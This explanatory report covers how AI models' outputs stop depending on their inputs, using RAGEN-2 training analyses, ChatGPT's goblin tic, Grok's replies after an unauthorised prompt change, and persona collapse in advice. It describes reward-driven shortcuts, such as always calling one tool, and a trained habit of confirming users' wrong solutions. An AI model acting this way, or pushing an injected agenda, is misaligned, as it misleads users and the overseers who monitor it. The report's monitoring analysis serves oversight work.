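The most successful of the twelve runs in this experiment had the lowest matching accuracy, and the least successful had the highest. Over all twelve, the rank correlation between success and matching accuracy is about −0.16. Without those two runs it is about +0.46, so the results don't rule out that input dependence matters. But an agent can tailor its reasoning closely to each puzzle and still perform poorly.

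An agent can also do fairly well while part of its behaviour does not depend on the problem. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, trained a model to answer questions with four tools for searching a database of facts. Under one reward scheme, it learned to make one tool call per question, always with the same tool, which was the only one that never returned an empty result. It still answered 32.5% of questions correctly. A correct answer contained something the tool had returned in only one of 3,531 questions, so the model was almost certainly answering from memory. A matching test on its final answers could have come out well, but one on its choice of tool would have scored no better than chance.

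### When every attempt earns the same reward

Wang and colleagues begin their explanation with how an agent learns from its attempts at a prompt. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that prompt, and the difference is the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In this version of Sokoban, each action subtracts 0.1 points, placing a box on a target adds 1 and finishing the puzzle adds 10. An agent that uses all ten actions without placing a box scores −1. If this happens in all sixteen attempts, every advantage is zero and the agent has nothing to learn from, whether its reasoning was careful or generic. If one attempt instead solves a one-box puzzle in six actions, it scores 10.4 and the average becomes about −0.3. The successful attempt then has an advantage of 10.7 and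 each of the others has −0.7, which strongly pushes the agent towards whatever worked for that puzzle.

The *gradient* is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the model. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the part that comes from rewards:

size of task gradient ≤ C × √(reward variance for that prompt)

C depends on how sensitive the model's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. When the variance is near zero, so is the gradient.

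Training also includes *regularisation*, which does not depend on the rewards. It consists of a penalty for drifting away from the reference model (the KL penalty) and a bonus for keeping entropy high. Wang and colleagues argue that when the task gradient fades, regularisation dominates and gradually removes the differences between the agent's reasoning on different problems. They call this a low *signal-to-noise ratio*.

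*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) independently supports the first half of this argument. It collected 190 maths problems on which a model's 512 attempts had either all succeeded or all failed. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. But this mainly limited how much the model changed, which is different from making it ignore the problems.

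The second half has several difficulties. To test it, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. As they expected, the task gradient grew with the variance while the regularisation gradient stayed about the same. However, in the graph in an earlier draft, *RAGEN-v2*, the scale for the task gradient runs to 24 under PPO and 9 under GRPO, while the scale for regularisation stops at 0.1. According to the caption, a substantial task gradient remained even when rewards hardly varied, though it carried almost no useful information. Random noise in that gradient may therefore have done more damage than regularisation.

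GRPO makes this noise worse because it divides each advantage by the spread of rewards for the prompt. If fifteen attempts score −1 and one scores −0.9 because it stopped an action early, this division gives that attempt as large an advantage as if it had solved the puzzle.

The KL penalty is also unlikely to be the cause. It has the same strength for every prompt, but it pulls the agent towards what the reference model would have written *for that prompt*, and the reference model's reasoning presumably depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that an agent kept close enough to its reference model must depend on its input to a similar degree.

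The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause of a fall in input dependence, because it rewards variety within each prompt. If it raised per-input diversity by 2 bits but pooled variety by only 1, input dependence would fall by 1 bit. In one comparison, however, input dependence stayed fairly steady in runs that used entropy or KL regularisation as the intervention, and dropped sharply in the baseline. Changing the strength of either regulariser also affected per-input diversity more than input dependence. A more direct test would be to train on prompts with little reward variance and switch both regularisers off.

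Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, blame the reward itself. They studied models trained on maths and programming problems and proved, under certain assumptions about the training settings, that common algorithms concentrate on one strategy for each question. They also proved that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent this if the best strategy's reward is far enough above the next best.

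Huang and colleagues study a loss of diversity among responses to the same input. Wang and colleagues blame a different failure on a reward signal that is too weak, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues' warning index is 1 when attempts at the same question pull the model in unrelated directions, and it rises as those directions align. It crossed an alarm threshold of 1.013 before accuracy collapsed. Because the index compares only attempts at the same question, it can't show whether an agent reasons the same way about different questions.

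### Training on prompts with varied rewards

To test the role of reward variance more directly, Wang and colleagues sorted Sokoban prompts into quarters by variance and trained a separate agent on each.

| Prompts used | Reward variance | Success rate | Input-dependence score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
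| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Input dependence fell steadily from the top quarter to the bottom. The paper reports that success did too, but success was slightly higher in the lowest quarter than in the third. Rewards hardly varied in either of those quarters, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of two groups than of four.

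It's still good evidence that agents learn better, and keep more input dependence, when their attempts earn different rewards. For learning, *MMR1* (2025) had already proved that a basic reinforcement learning algorithm's guaranteed expected improvement from a prompt rises with the prompt's reward variance. Neither result shows that regularisation causes the loss of input dependence. The quarters also contained different puzzles, since rewards hardly vary when a puzzle is so hard that every attempt fails or so easy that every attempt succeeds.

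The remedy is to skip prompts with little reward variance. Each round, a filter ranks the prompts by variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their variances add up to at least 90% of the total. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the total is 15 and the target is 13.5. The first three variances add up to 13 and the fourth brings the sum to 14, so the agent learns from four prompts that round. Learning from fewer prompts also reduced the time per round by 26–41% on Sokoban.

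The main results cover 40 combinations of task and training set-up. The filter raised the highest success rate in 30, lowered it in 8 by at most 3 percentage points, and left it unchanged in 2. With PPO and the main model, the highest success rate rose from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. It stayed at 97.9% on Countdown, where there was little room for improvement.

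*RAGEN-2* reports what appears to be the same Sokoban set-up four times, with success rates of 13–17% without the filter and 24–38% with it. The ranges don't overlap, so the gain on Sokoban is probably real. Changes of two or three points elsewhere are much less convincing and may be luck.

The filter also has some clear failures:

- In a separate FrozenLake run with GRPO, it lowered success by 5 points. Reward variance was similar for every prompt, so the filter had no good basis for choosing between them.
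- When the researchers made moves in FrozenLake more random, the filter's advantage lasted up to 50% randomness and disappeared at 80–100%. Rewards varied a lot in those conditions, but mostly by chance.
- A variant kept every prompt but learned from only half of the attempts, those with the highest and lowest rewards. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the input-dependence score fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

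Some of the benefit may be faster learning. *Prompt replay* (2026) also favours prompts with a strong learning signal, and its model reached high accuracy sooner than the baseline, but the baseline caught up with more training.

### What carries over to a live assistant

The part most useful to an operator is the matching test, because it checks replies against requests. The test should also respond to a partial failure. Wang and colleagues prove that if a fraction α of outputs comes from a template shared by all prompts, input dependence falls to at most 1 − α of its previous value. Suppose an assistant normally passes a 64-way matching test 90% of the time, and a fault makes a fifth of its replies generic. Its accuracy would fall to about 72%:

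(0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 1.6%) = 72.3%

If only 5% of replies became generic, which would barely change the average similarity between replies, accuracy would still fall to about 86%.

Wang and colleagues' calculation is harder because it requires the probability of a customer's reply given each of 63 other customers' requests. An operator running its own open-weight model can compute this. One that rents a model may get only the finished text, but it can use matching tests that don't need model probabilities. Testing 10,000 replies in batches of 64 requires 640,000 probability calculations, so most operators would test a sample.

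A low score is also harder to interpret in live traffic. A program generated the Sokoban puzzles, so few were likely to be the same, but customers often ask the same thing. If 58 of 64 messages ask about the same website outage, even a perfect assistant would score only about 11% on the matching test. The test could match the six other replies to their requests, plus about one of the 58 by chance. The operator would have to group equivalent requests before running the test.

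The early warning may not carry over to a deployed assistant either. Wang and colleagues tracked a model over hundreds of rounds of training, while a program checked whether it had succeeded. A deployed model usually stays the same between updates, and a fault that drops the customer's message would cut input dependence all at once, without a gradual decline to give warning. But an operator rarely knows whether each reply solved the customer's problem, so a drop in input dependence could be a useful signal even if it came no earlier than the harm.

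The biggest gap is that *RAGEN-2* tested the agents' reasoning and deliberately left out their actions. Customers see an assistant's answer but may never see its reasoning. An assistant could begin every case with "I should check the order and apply the returns policy" and then give each customer the right answer. It could also reason carefully about a missing parcel and then send a stock apology. To detect stock replies like this, an operator has to run the matching test on what customers receive.

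## ChatGPT's goblins and Grok's South Africa replies

Unlike Wang and colleagues' agents, ChatGPT and Grok were live products used by the public. In both, answers to unrelated questions came to share a subject that nobody had asked about. ChatGPT mentioned goblins more and more often over several months. Overnight, Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Both assistants could still answer the question they were given, so neither had stopped using its input altogether. The two cases are useful to compare because the shared material took up a tiny part of ChatGPT's output and a large part of Grok's.

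### A few more goblins than usual

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the complaints prompted a check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

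A 175% rise means ChatGPT mentioned goblins 2.75 times as often, but OpenAI hasn't published the starting rate. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the rise, fewer than three in 10,000 would have afterwards, and most users would never have seen one. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

It's also hard to object to any single example. *Goblins*, a newsletter article, quotes "Tiny SourceKit goblin has been escorted from the premises" from an answer about code, which anyone who read it once would probably take for a joke. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs, and notes that identifying one takes repeated observations. A Google employee made such observations by searching the chat logs of agents running on a later model,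 GPT-5.5. According to Gizmodo, one agent had used "goblin" several times in a single day, roughly where a person might say "thingy".

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, which users also noticed. In March 2026, weeks before OpenAI published its explanation, pants2, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, asked about it in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*. One reply suggested that engineers have long blamed faults on "gremlins in the machine", and that such metaphors are efficient for a model writing explanations. That guess was sensible, but the creatures weren't spread fairly evenly across ChatGPT, as they should have been if the model had simply picked up a common way of talking.

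### Counting a word by segment

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added instructions about style to every conversation. The instructions for the one called Nerdy described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". OpenAI found that Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". To see how much more frequent the word was there, divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

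Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

Everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

26.7 / 0.342 = 78

Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the figures from OpenAI's chart of how each personality changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | GPT-5.4 as a multiple of GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
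| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

The increase was larger for personalities that sound more playful. A single count for the whole product would have revealed a problem but understated its size and not helped identify the cause. If the 66.7% figure describes GPT-5.4, Nerdy's share of responses stayed the same, and mentions everywhere else rose by 64%, as they did in Default, then total mentions rose roughly 4.5-fold, compared with 40-fold within Nerdy.

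Pooled counts can also change when the model hasn't. If Nerdy's share of responses had doubled to 5%, total mentions would have risen by about two-thirds with no change in how any personality behaved. So the operator has to compare each segment with its own past. It also needs a reliable record of which model was running, and the model's name may not be enough. Wu and colleagues note that in September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a version meant to repeat itself less and kept the same name.

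Frequency still doesn't show whether a word belongs in the answer. Wu and colleagues propose two numbers for each model, language and subject area:

Incidence = responses containing the expression / all responses

Unwarranted incidence = responses in which at least one use of it is unnecessary or inappropriate / all responses

OpenAI's search for related habits shows why the second is needed. It identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Someone has to read the matches to tell the difference. If 275 answers in a million mention a goblin, a reviewer has only those 275 to read.

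The larger difficulty is knowing what to count. OpenAI checked "goblin" because one employee happened to notice it. An operator could count every word instead, but checking 50,000 words in six personalities means 300,000 comparisons. A threshold that chance crosses 1% of the time would then produce about 3,000 false alarms, so the threshold has to be much stricter. At the hypothetical starting rate of one in 10,000, a million answers would normally contain about 100 with a goblin, give or take about 10, so a jump to 275 would still pass almost any threshold.

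Some habits have no telltale word. Bogdanovici argues on a personal blog that OpenAI focused on goblins partly because they are easy to detect, and that the same kind of training could spread a habit of using certain argumentative structures without anyone noticing. Even the goblin habit can appear in a form that a search for the word would miss. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the result looked much more like a goblin.

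### A reward that favoured creatures

To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited, where about half would be expected if mentioning creatures had no effect on the score. OpenAI doesn't say how large the preference was, but even a small one could have been enough, because preference tuning can turn small differences in reward into big differences in a model's outputs.

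This reward explains the goblins in Nerdy but not those in other personalities, because training applied it only when the Nerdy instructions were present. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. To use invented numbers, goblins might have tripled from 8% to 24% of Nerdy outputs and from 0.1% to 0.3% of the others, but only the first increase would be obvious to someone reading samples.

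Training on the model's own outputs could then reinforce the habit. Developers often take good outputs from one round of training and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward favours playful answers and some of those contain goblins, the examples will contain goblins too, and the next model will learn from them. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

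The evidence for the reward's role is good, since it comes from comparing outputs for the same task. The evidence for the feedback loop is weaker. OpenAI found the words in the training data, but its account doesn't describe training a model without those examples and counting mentions of goblins again.

Outside researchers have since studied the first kind of spread in small models. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to use the word "Goblin" in every answer under one system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), then tested them under other prompts. In all, they used 15 training prompts and four habits, including confirming a user's wrong solution to a problem, which produced 120 trained models. Some habits stayed confined to the training prompt, but others, such as those learned under "You are a helpful assistant",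 appeared under almost every prompt tested.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt, and that training under a prompt that keeps the model close to this default changes the persona itself, so the habit spreads to other prompts. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default before training. The further a prompt moved it, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt after training, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

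They also tried to change the spread directly. They first trained a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would by default, then taught it the goblin habit under that prompt. The gap between the goblin rate under the playful prompt and the average rate under other prompts shrank from 61.9 to 51.3 percentage points. But it also shrank, to 55.0 points, when they matched the playful persona to a different one, called Competitor. Much of the effect on goblins may therefore come from extra training of any kind. The evidence is better for the habit of agreeing with wrong solutions, where the gap fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points when they matched the persona to the default, and to between 11 and 14 points when they matched it to others.

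These models learned from examples that all contained the word, whereas OpenAI rewarded it only incidentally. The experiment therefore shows that such leaks can happen, but does less to explain this one. For an operator, this means a change meant for one group of users can alter the answers everyone else gets.

### Whether the goblins went away

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. Much of that fall may not reflect any change in the model, because by the figures above, moving every Nerdy user to an average alternative personality would by itself cut total mentions by about two-thirds. For future models, OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words.

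GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction against it. Willison (2026) published the instruction on 28 April, the day before OpenAI's explanation. It bans mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". PC Gamer calls this a band aid that doesn't fix the root cause. That's fair for GPT-5.5, although the changes to the reward and the training data address the cause in later models.

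Outsiders who tried to confirm the habit got different results depending on how much text they had. Arena, a site where people compare AI models, plotted how often creature words appeared in its own traffic and confirmed the rise. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post, describes an hour spent trying to get models to mention goblins, usually with ten answers per model to each prompt. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in none of its ten answers when asked what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. It also never chose "goblin" when asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", while the older GPT-5.2 did so eight times out of ten.

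*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* took these results as evidence against the theory that human feedback training had caused the goblins, and suggested coding personas as a more likely cause. Soon afterwards, OpenAI attributed the goblins to a training reward. The tests were too small to settle much. Even if 26% of answers to a prompt mentioned goblins, a set of ten answers would contain no mention about 5% of the time, and the real rate in ordinary conversation was surely far lower.

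It isn't clear whether the newest models still mention goblins too often. OpenAI's account stops at GPT-5.5. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study for the marketing firm Graphite, dates the overuse to GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.5, which suggests that it has faded since. But Wu and colleagues, whose review runs to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest releases.

Other habits have taken their place. Druck compared 10,000 human articles with 10,000 on the same topics from each of nine models, and found about 3,700 overused expressions in GPT-6 Astra's writing, slightly more than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Of the expressions that either model overused, only 45% were overused by both. Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol, and Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra. The study covered articles, not conversations, but it suggests that a fixed list of suspicious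 words would soon go out of date.

### Grok on 14 May 2025

X users can ask Grok a question by tagging it in a post, and it often replies publicly in under 450 characters, according to PolitiFact. On 14 May 2025, many of those replies brought up South Africa. In an example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok gave them and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers.

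Accounts differ on how widespread this was. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* says that it happened no matter what users asked. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (Wiggers, 2025) more cautiously describes replies to dozens of posts "in certain contexts". Dozens of examples show that Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations, but not what share of its replies mentioned it.

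The cause is better established. xAI said in a statement quoted by 404 Media that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that Wednesday. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Newsday (2025) reports that an xAI employee made it, and Samaa TV reports that it bypassed the company's usual review. xAI didn't say what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

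Before that, when Nolan and Smith (2025) asked Grok about the replies for *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, the chatbot attributed them to an instruction from xAI. The company later gave a similar account but called the change unauthorised. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, though, because the chatbot can produce a plausible story without access to the facts. When a user asked why some of the replies had disappeared from X, Grok offered only a guess about the platform's moderation policies.

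Engadget says the replies began in the early hours of 14 May, and 404 Media says they lasted "a few hours". No published account seems to give the time they stopped.

As far as the public record shows, users of X noticed the problem first. They reported the replies that Wednesday and shared screenshots, and xAI posted its explanation late on Thursday. The pattern was easier for them to spot than for ChatGPT's users, whose conversations are private, because anyone could read Grok's replies to other people and see the same subject come up under a question about baseball.

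xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its review of changes and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, as SpaceDaily reports. Two months later Grok posted praise of Hitler, and xAI took it offline temporarily.

### What a monitor might have caught

Neither company has described running an automatic check for sameness on these incidents, so the comparison below uses invented rates, not test results.

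A matching test would probably have missed both, because the answers still fit their requests and only had something extra added. The reply about Gunnar Henderson contains his statistics, so a program could easily pick out the question behind it. An explanation of a software fault still explains that fault when it also mentions a goblin.

The goblins would have barely changed measures of how similar whole answers are. At the earlier rate of 2.75 mentions in 10,000 answers, only about one pair of answers in 13 million would have a goblin in both. Even if that raised the pair's similarity by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average over all pairs would rise by less than four billionths. Looking at each answer's nearest neighbour wouldn't help much either, because one word hardly changes the embedding of a 300-word answer. But word counts would show the change in a day's traffic, provided the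 operator counted the right word or every word.

Grok's replies should have been much easier to catch. Suppose it posted 1,000 replies an hour, one of which normally mentioned South Africa, and the new instruction put the subject into 5% of them. A program that groups replies by topic would put about 50 in the South Africa group instead of the usual one. The average similarity over all pairs would still barely change, as with any fault confined to 5% of replies.

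Grouping whole replies could go wrong, because a reply that is half about baseball may end up with other replies about baseball. Splitting replies into sentences before grouping them would avoid this. The short length of Grok's posts also helps, because an added passage takes up much of the text. Word counts would also have worked here, since the counts for "genocide" and "Africa" would both have jumped within the hour.

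Replies can also suddenly share a topic for a legitimate reason, such as major news from South Africa. The operator can tell the difference by reading the requests. If 45 of the 50 people had asked about baseball, television or other unrelated subjects, the topic came from the assistant's side.

Fixed test questions would separate the two cases even more sharply. If an operator sends 100 unrelated questions after each change to the prompt, the test has less than a 1% chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of replies, but a 97% chance of missing a goblin rate of 2.75 in 10,000. A test that runs only when somebody submits a change for review would not have run at xAI that night, because the change skipped review. The operator would have to send the questions on a timer or check live replies.

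## Advice that stays the same whoever asks

ChatGPT and Grok answered people's questions and then added something irrelevant. An assistant that gives personal advice can fail while staying on topic, by accurately repeating someone's details, sympathising, and then recommending what it recommends to everybody. A matching test would miss this, because the details in the reply would identify the request. An operator would have to look at the recommendation, or the reply's general approach, on its own and check whether it depends on what the person wrote.

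### Persona collapse

A grieving person may need comfort, someone who blames everyone else for their debts may need a challenge, and someone filling in a tax form needs to know which box to tick. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models vary their approach in this way. They call the approach of a single reply its *persona*, and a model's narrowing to one default approach *persona collapse*.

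They score each reply on two scales. *Hedonic impact* is −1 for a reply that is hard to hear, 0 for a neutral one and +1 for a soothing one. *Agency and reality orientation* runs from −2, for a reply that distorts the situation or takes the decision away from the person, to +2, for one that helps them face the situation and make their own choice. Purely practical tips score 0. Together the scores give five personas:

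| Persona | Hedonic impact | Agency and reality | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healer | 0 or +1 | Above 0 | Supports the person and helps them think |
| Stoic | −1 | Above 0 | Challenges the person and helps them think |
| Technician | 0 | 0 | Gives neutral, practical help |
| Enabler | +1, or 0 if agency is negative | 0 or below | Comforts or instructs without helping them think |
| Doomer | −1 | 0 or below | Challenges without offering a way forward |

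Kumar and colleagues took 1,280 posts from 13 Reddit forums on subjects such as debt, depression and marriage, and compared the top-rated human comment on each with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models were not told which forum a post came from. Three other models acted as judges and assigned the personas. The last column of the table gives the effective number of personas, which works like the Vendi Score and runs from 1 (every reply has the same persona) to 5 (all five are equally common).

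| | Healer share, GPT-5.4-nano as judge | Healer share, Gemma as judge | Healer share, Qwen as judge | Effective number of personas, range over judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top human comments | 46.2% | 13.8% | 14.5% | 3.87–4.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.8% | 78.8% | 92.0% | 1.01–2.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 63.4% | 75.3% | 1.24–2.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.3% | 55.4% | 65.4% | 1.45–3.10 |

The models' replies were less varied than people's according to all three judges, but only GPT-5.4-nano put nearly every reply in one category. On 427 replies that one of the researchers scored by hand, GPT-5.4-nano matched the researcher's score 73% of the time for hedonic impact but only 47% of the time for agency and reality. The evidence that models vary less than people is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much less.

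The entropy of a model's personas also limits how much a reply's persona can reveal about the situation. For Gemini 3 Pro, that limit is 0.54 bits by GPT-5.4-nano's labels. By Gemma's labels it is 1.63 bits, which is too high to rule out much. Both figures cover only the approach, and two comforting replies may still give different practical advice.

Gemini 3 Pro adapted its approach somewhat. In one of the forums, readers vote on whether the poster behaved badly. For posts where they voted that the poster had, GPT-5.4-nano labeled 93% of the top comments as something other than Healer, compared with 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies. GPT-5.1's share of non-Healer replies was no higher than 1.1% in any type of situation.

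### More variety, worse advice

Kumar and colleagues next tried to repair the finished Olmo 3 Instruct model. The obvious method was to train it on the human comments, which raised its effective number of personas from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, depending on the version. The figure for the human comments on the same posts was 4.08. An operator monitoring cross-input diversity would have judged the repair a success.

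The advice got worse, though. Where the human comment was Stoic, 57–68% of the imitation models' replies were Doomer, so the models had learned to be harsh but not useful. Kumar and colleagues asked 178 people with experience of giving advice to rank replies without knowing their source. These raters placed each imitation model above the original only about a quarter of the time, both for what the poster would want now and for what would help in the longer term.

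A better method took the approach from the human comment and left the wording to the model:

1. A model reconstructs a reason why the human's approach might suit the situation.
2. Olmo writes three replies guided by that reason and three without it.
3. Olmo trains on whichever reply is closest in approach to the human comment.
4. In a round of reinforcement learning, Olmo writes eight new replies to each situation, and a judge rewards quality without seeing the human comment.

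The finished model sees only the situation. To measure its fit, Kumar and colleagues replaced the two unconstructive personas with their constructive versions, so that a Doomer comment called for a Stoic reply and an Enabler comment for a Healer one. The model matched this target 32.6% of the time after the third step and 40.7% after the fourth. They also measured how often it challenged the poster:

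| | When a judge thought a challenge was warranted | When it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation models | 52.6–55.5% | 11.5–14.5% |
| Repaired model | 51.0% | 6.4% |

The difference between the columns matters more than either figure alone, because an assistant that challenged everybody would score 100% in both. The repaired model challenged people who needed it almost as often as the imitation models did, and challenged people who didn't need it about half as often.

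Human raters liked the repaired model less than these figures suggest. A second group of 159 raters preferred it to the original 56.3% of the time for longer-term help and 49.5% of the time for immediate appeal. They also rated its replies as slightly more harmful, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, whereas the judge models had predicted less harm.

The original model may already have had the information it needed. Kumar and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict from the situation alone whether the target was support, challenge or practical help. The probe identified the target 65.4% of the time, averaged over the three targets. The model's replies matched the target 30.8% of the time, slightly worse than the 33.3% it would have scored by always choosing Healer. When the situation called for a challenge, the probe was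 right 75% of the time, while the replies matched the target only 5% of the time.

A probe that used only the model's embeddings of the input words reached 59.9%, so much of the signal may reflect the topic of the post. The signal therefore doesn't prove that the model represented the right response internally but failed to produce it.

### Warning signs and recommendations

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compares the recommendations of four inexpensive models with the top-voted comment on each of 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum.

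The models used warning terms such as "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did, but gave different advice. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. In the top comment, someone called this controlling behaviour and told her, "Start making an exit plan." GPT-4.1-nano suggested couples counselling and an open conversation about boundaries.

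Van Nuenen measured this across all the posts with a *leave ratio*. This is the number of expressions such as "leave", "break up" and "divorce", divided by the combined number of those expressions and ones such as "communicate", "forgive" and "couples therapy". The second column below covers 153 posts on which at least 70% of the longer, well-rated comments used language about leaving.

| | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-consensus posts |
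|---|---|---|
| Top comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |

A word count is a crude measure because it counts "I can't tell you whether to leave" towards leaving. But two people who compared 50 pairs of replies also judged the human reply more in favour of leaving 76% of the time.

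Van Nuenen emphasises that the gap was widest where commenters agreed most, and concludes that there is a limit to how directive the models will be, however clear the case. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that these models recommended leaving much less often than the forum did but still varied their advice with the situation. The models' average rose by roughly half, from about 0.30 to 0.46, and the commenters' average rose by a similar proportion. Van Nuenen also selected those 153 posts for their comments about leaving, which raised the commenters' figure.

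Another comparison tests more directly whether recognising harm changed the models' advice. All four models independently chose a category involving harm for 891 posts. Their leave ratio was 0.39 on those posts and 0.28 on posts where none of them chose such a category. Recognising harm therefore raised the ratio by 0.11, but the models' ratio remained far below the commenters' 0.64 on the 891 posts.

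Therapy language, such as "healing", "self-worth" and "boundaries", was two to nearly five times as common in the models' advice. It appeared even when someone asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more. The top commenter said to divide it by income, "60/40 if he makes 50% more." A model's reply was about honouring her boundaries around financial security.

Van Nuenen reports that commenters used therapy language selectively, while the models spread it evenly over topics. The evidence is the coefficient of variation (the spread between topics divided by the average), which was 0.99 for commenters and 0.39 for the models. But the models' average was about three times as high, which lowers their coefficient. In absolute terms, their usage may have varied between topics about as much as the commenters' did.

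Some of the models' reluctance to recommend leaving was a default that instructions could change. When van Nuenen asked them to answer 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%.

### A default that people can override

A cautious default does less damage if a relevant detail can override it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that suggests recipes containing animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. The paper uses *default collapse* to mean that nearly all of a model's answers to neutral requests take one perspective, and *steerability* to mean the model's ability to take a different perspective when told to.

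To see whether training could damage both, they used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. The questions covered six pairs of opposing values, and they trained a separate copy of each model towards each side. They then asked each question three times, once without giving a perspective and once with an instruction to answer according to each side. A question counted as steerable only if the model obeyed both instructions.

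The results for Llama-3.1, on questions it hadn't trained on, were:

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After further training to recognise both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side when the prompt is neutral | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Identifies which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The last column shows that a model can keep a strong default and still follow instructions to depart from it. The further training contained no instructions to take a side, only questions about which answer matched a description, although the two tasks were worded similarly.

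In these tests, the model had to choose between two supplied answers, which made the loss look worse than it was in free text. Dierking and colleagues also had a judge rate free-text answers on a seven-point scale. With 7 as the trained side, the trained models averaged 6.1 with a neutral prompt and 2.9 when told to take the opposite side. The untrained model scored 1.7 with the same instruction. Training had weakened the effect of the instruction, but the answers still moved by more than three points.

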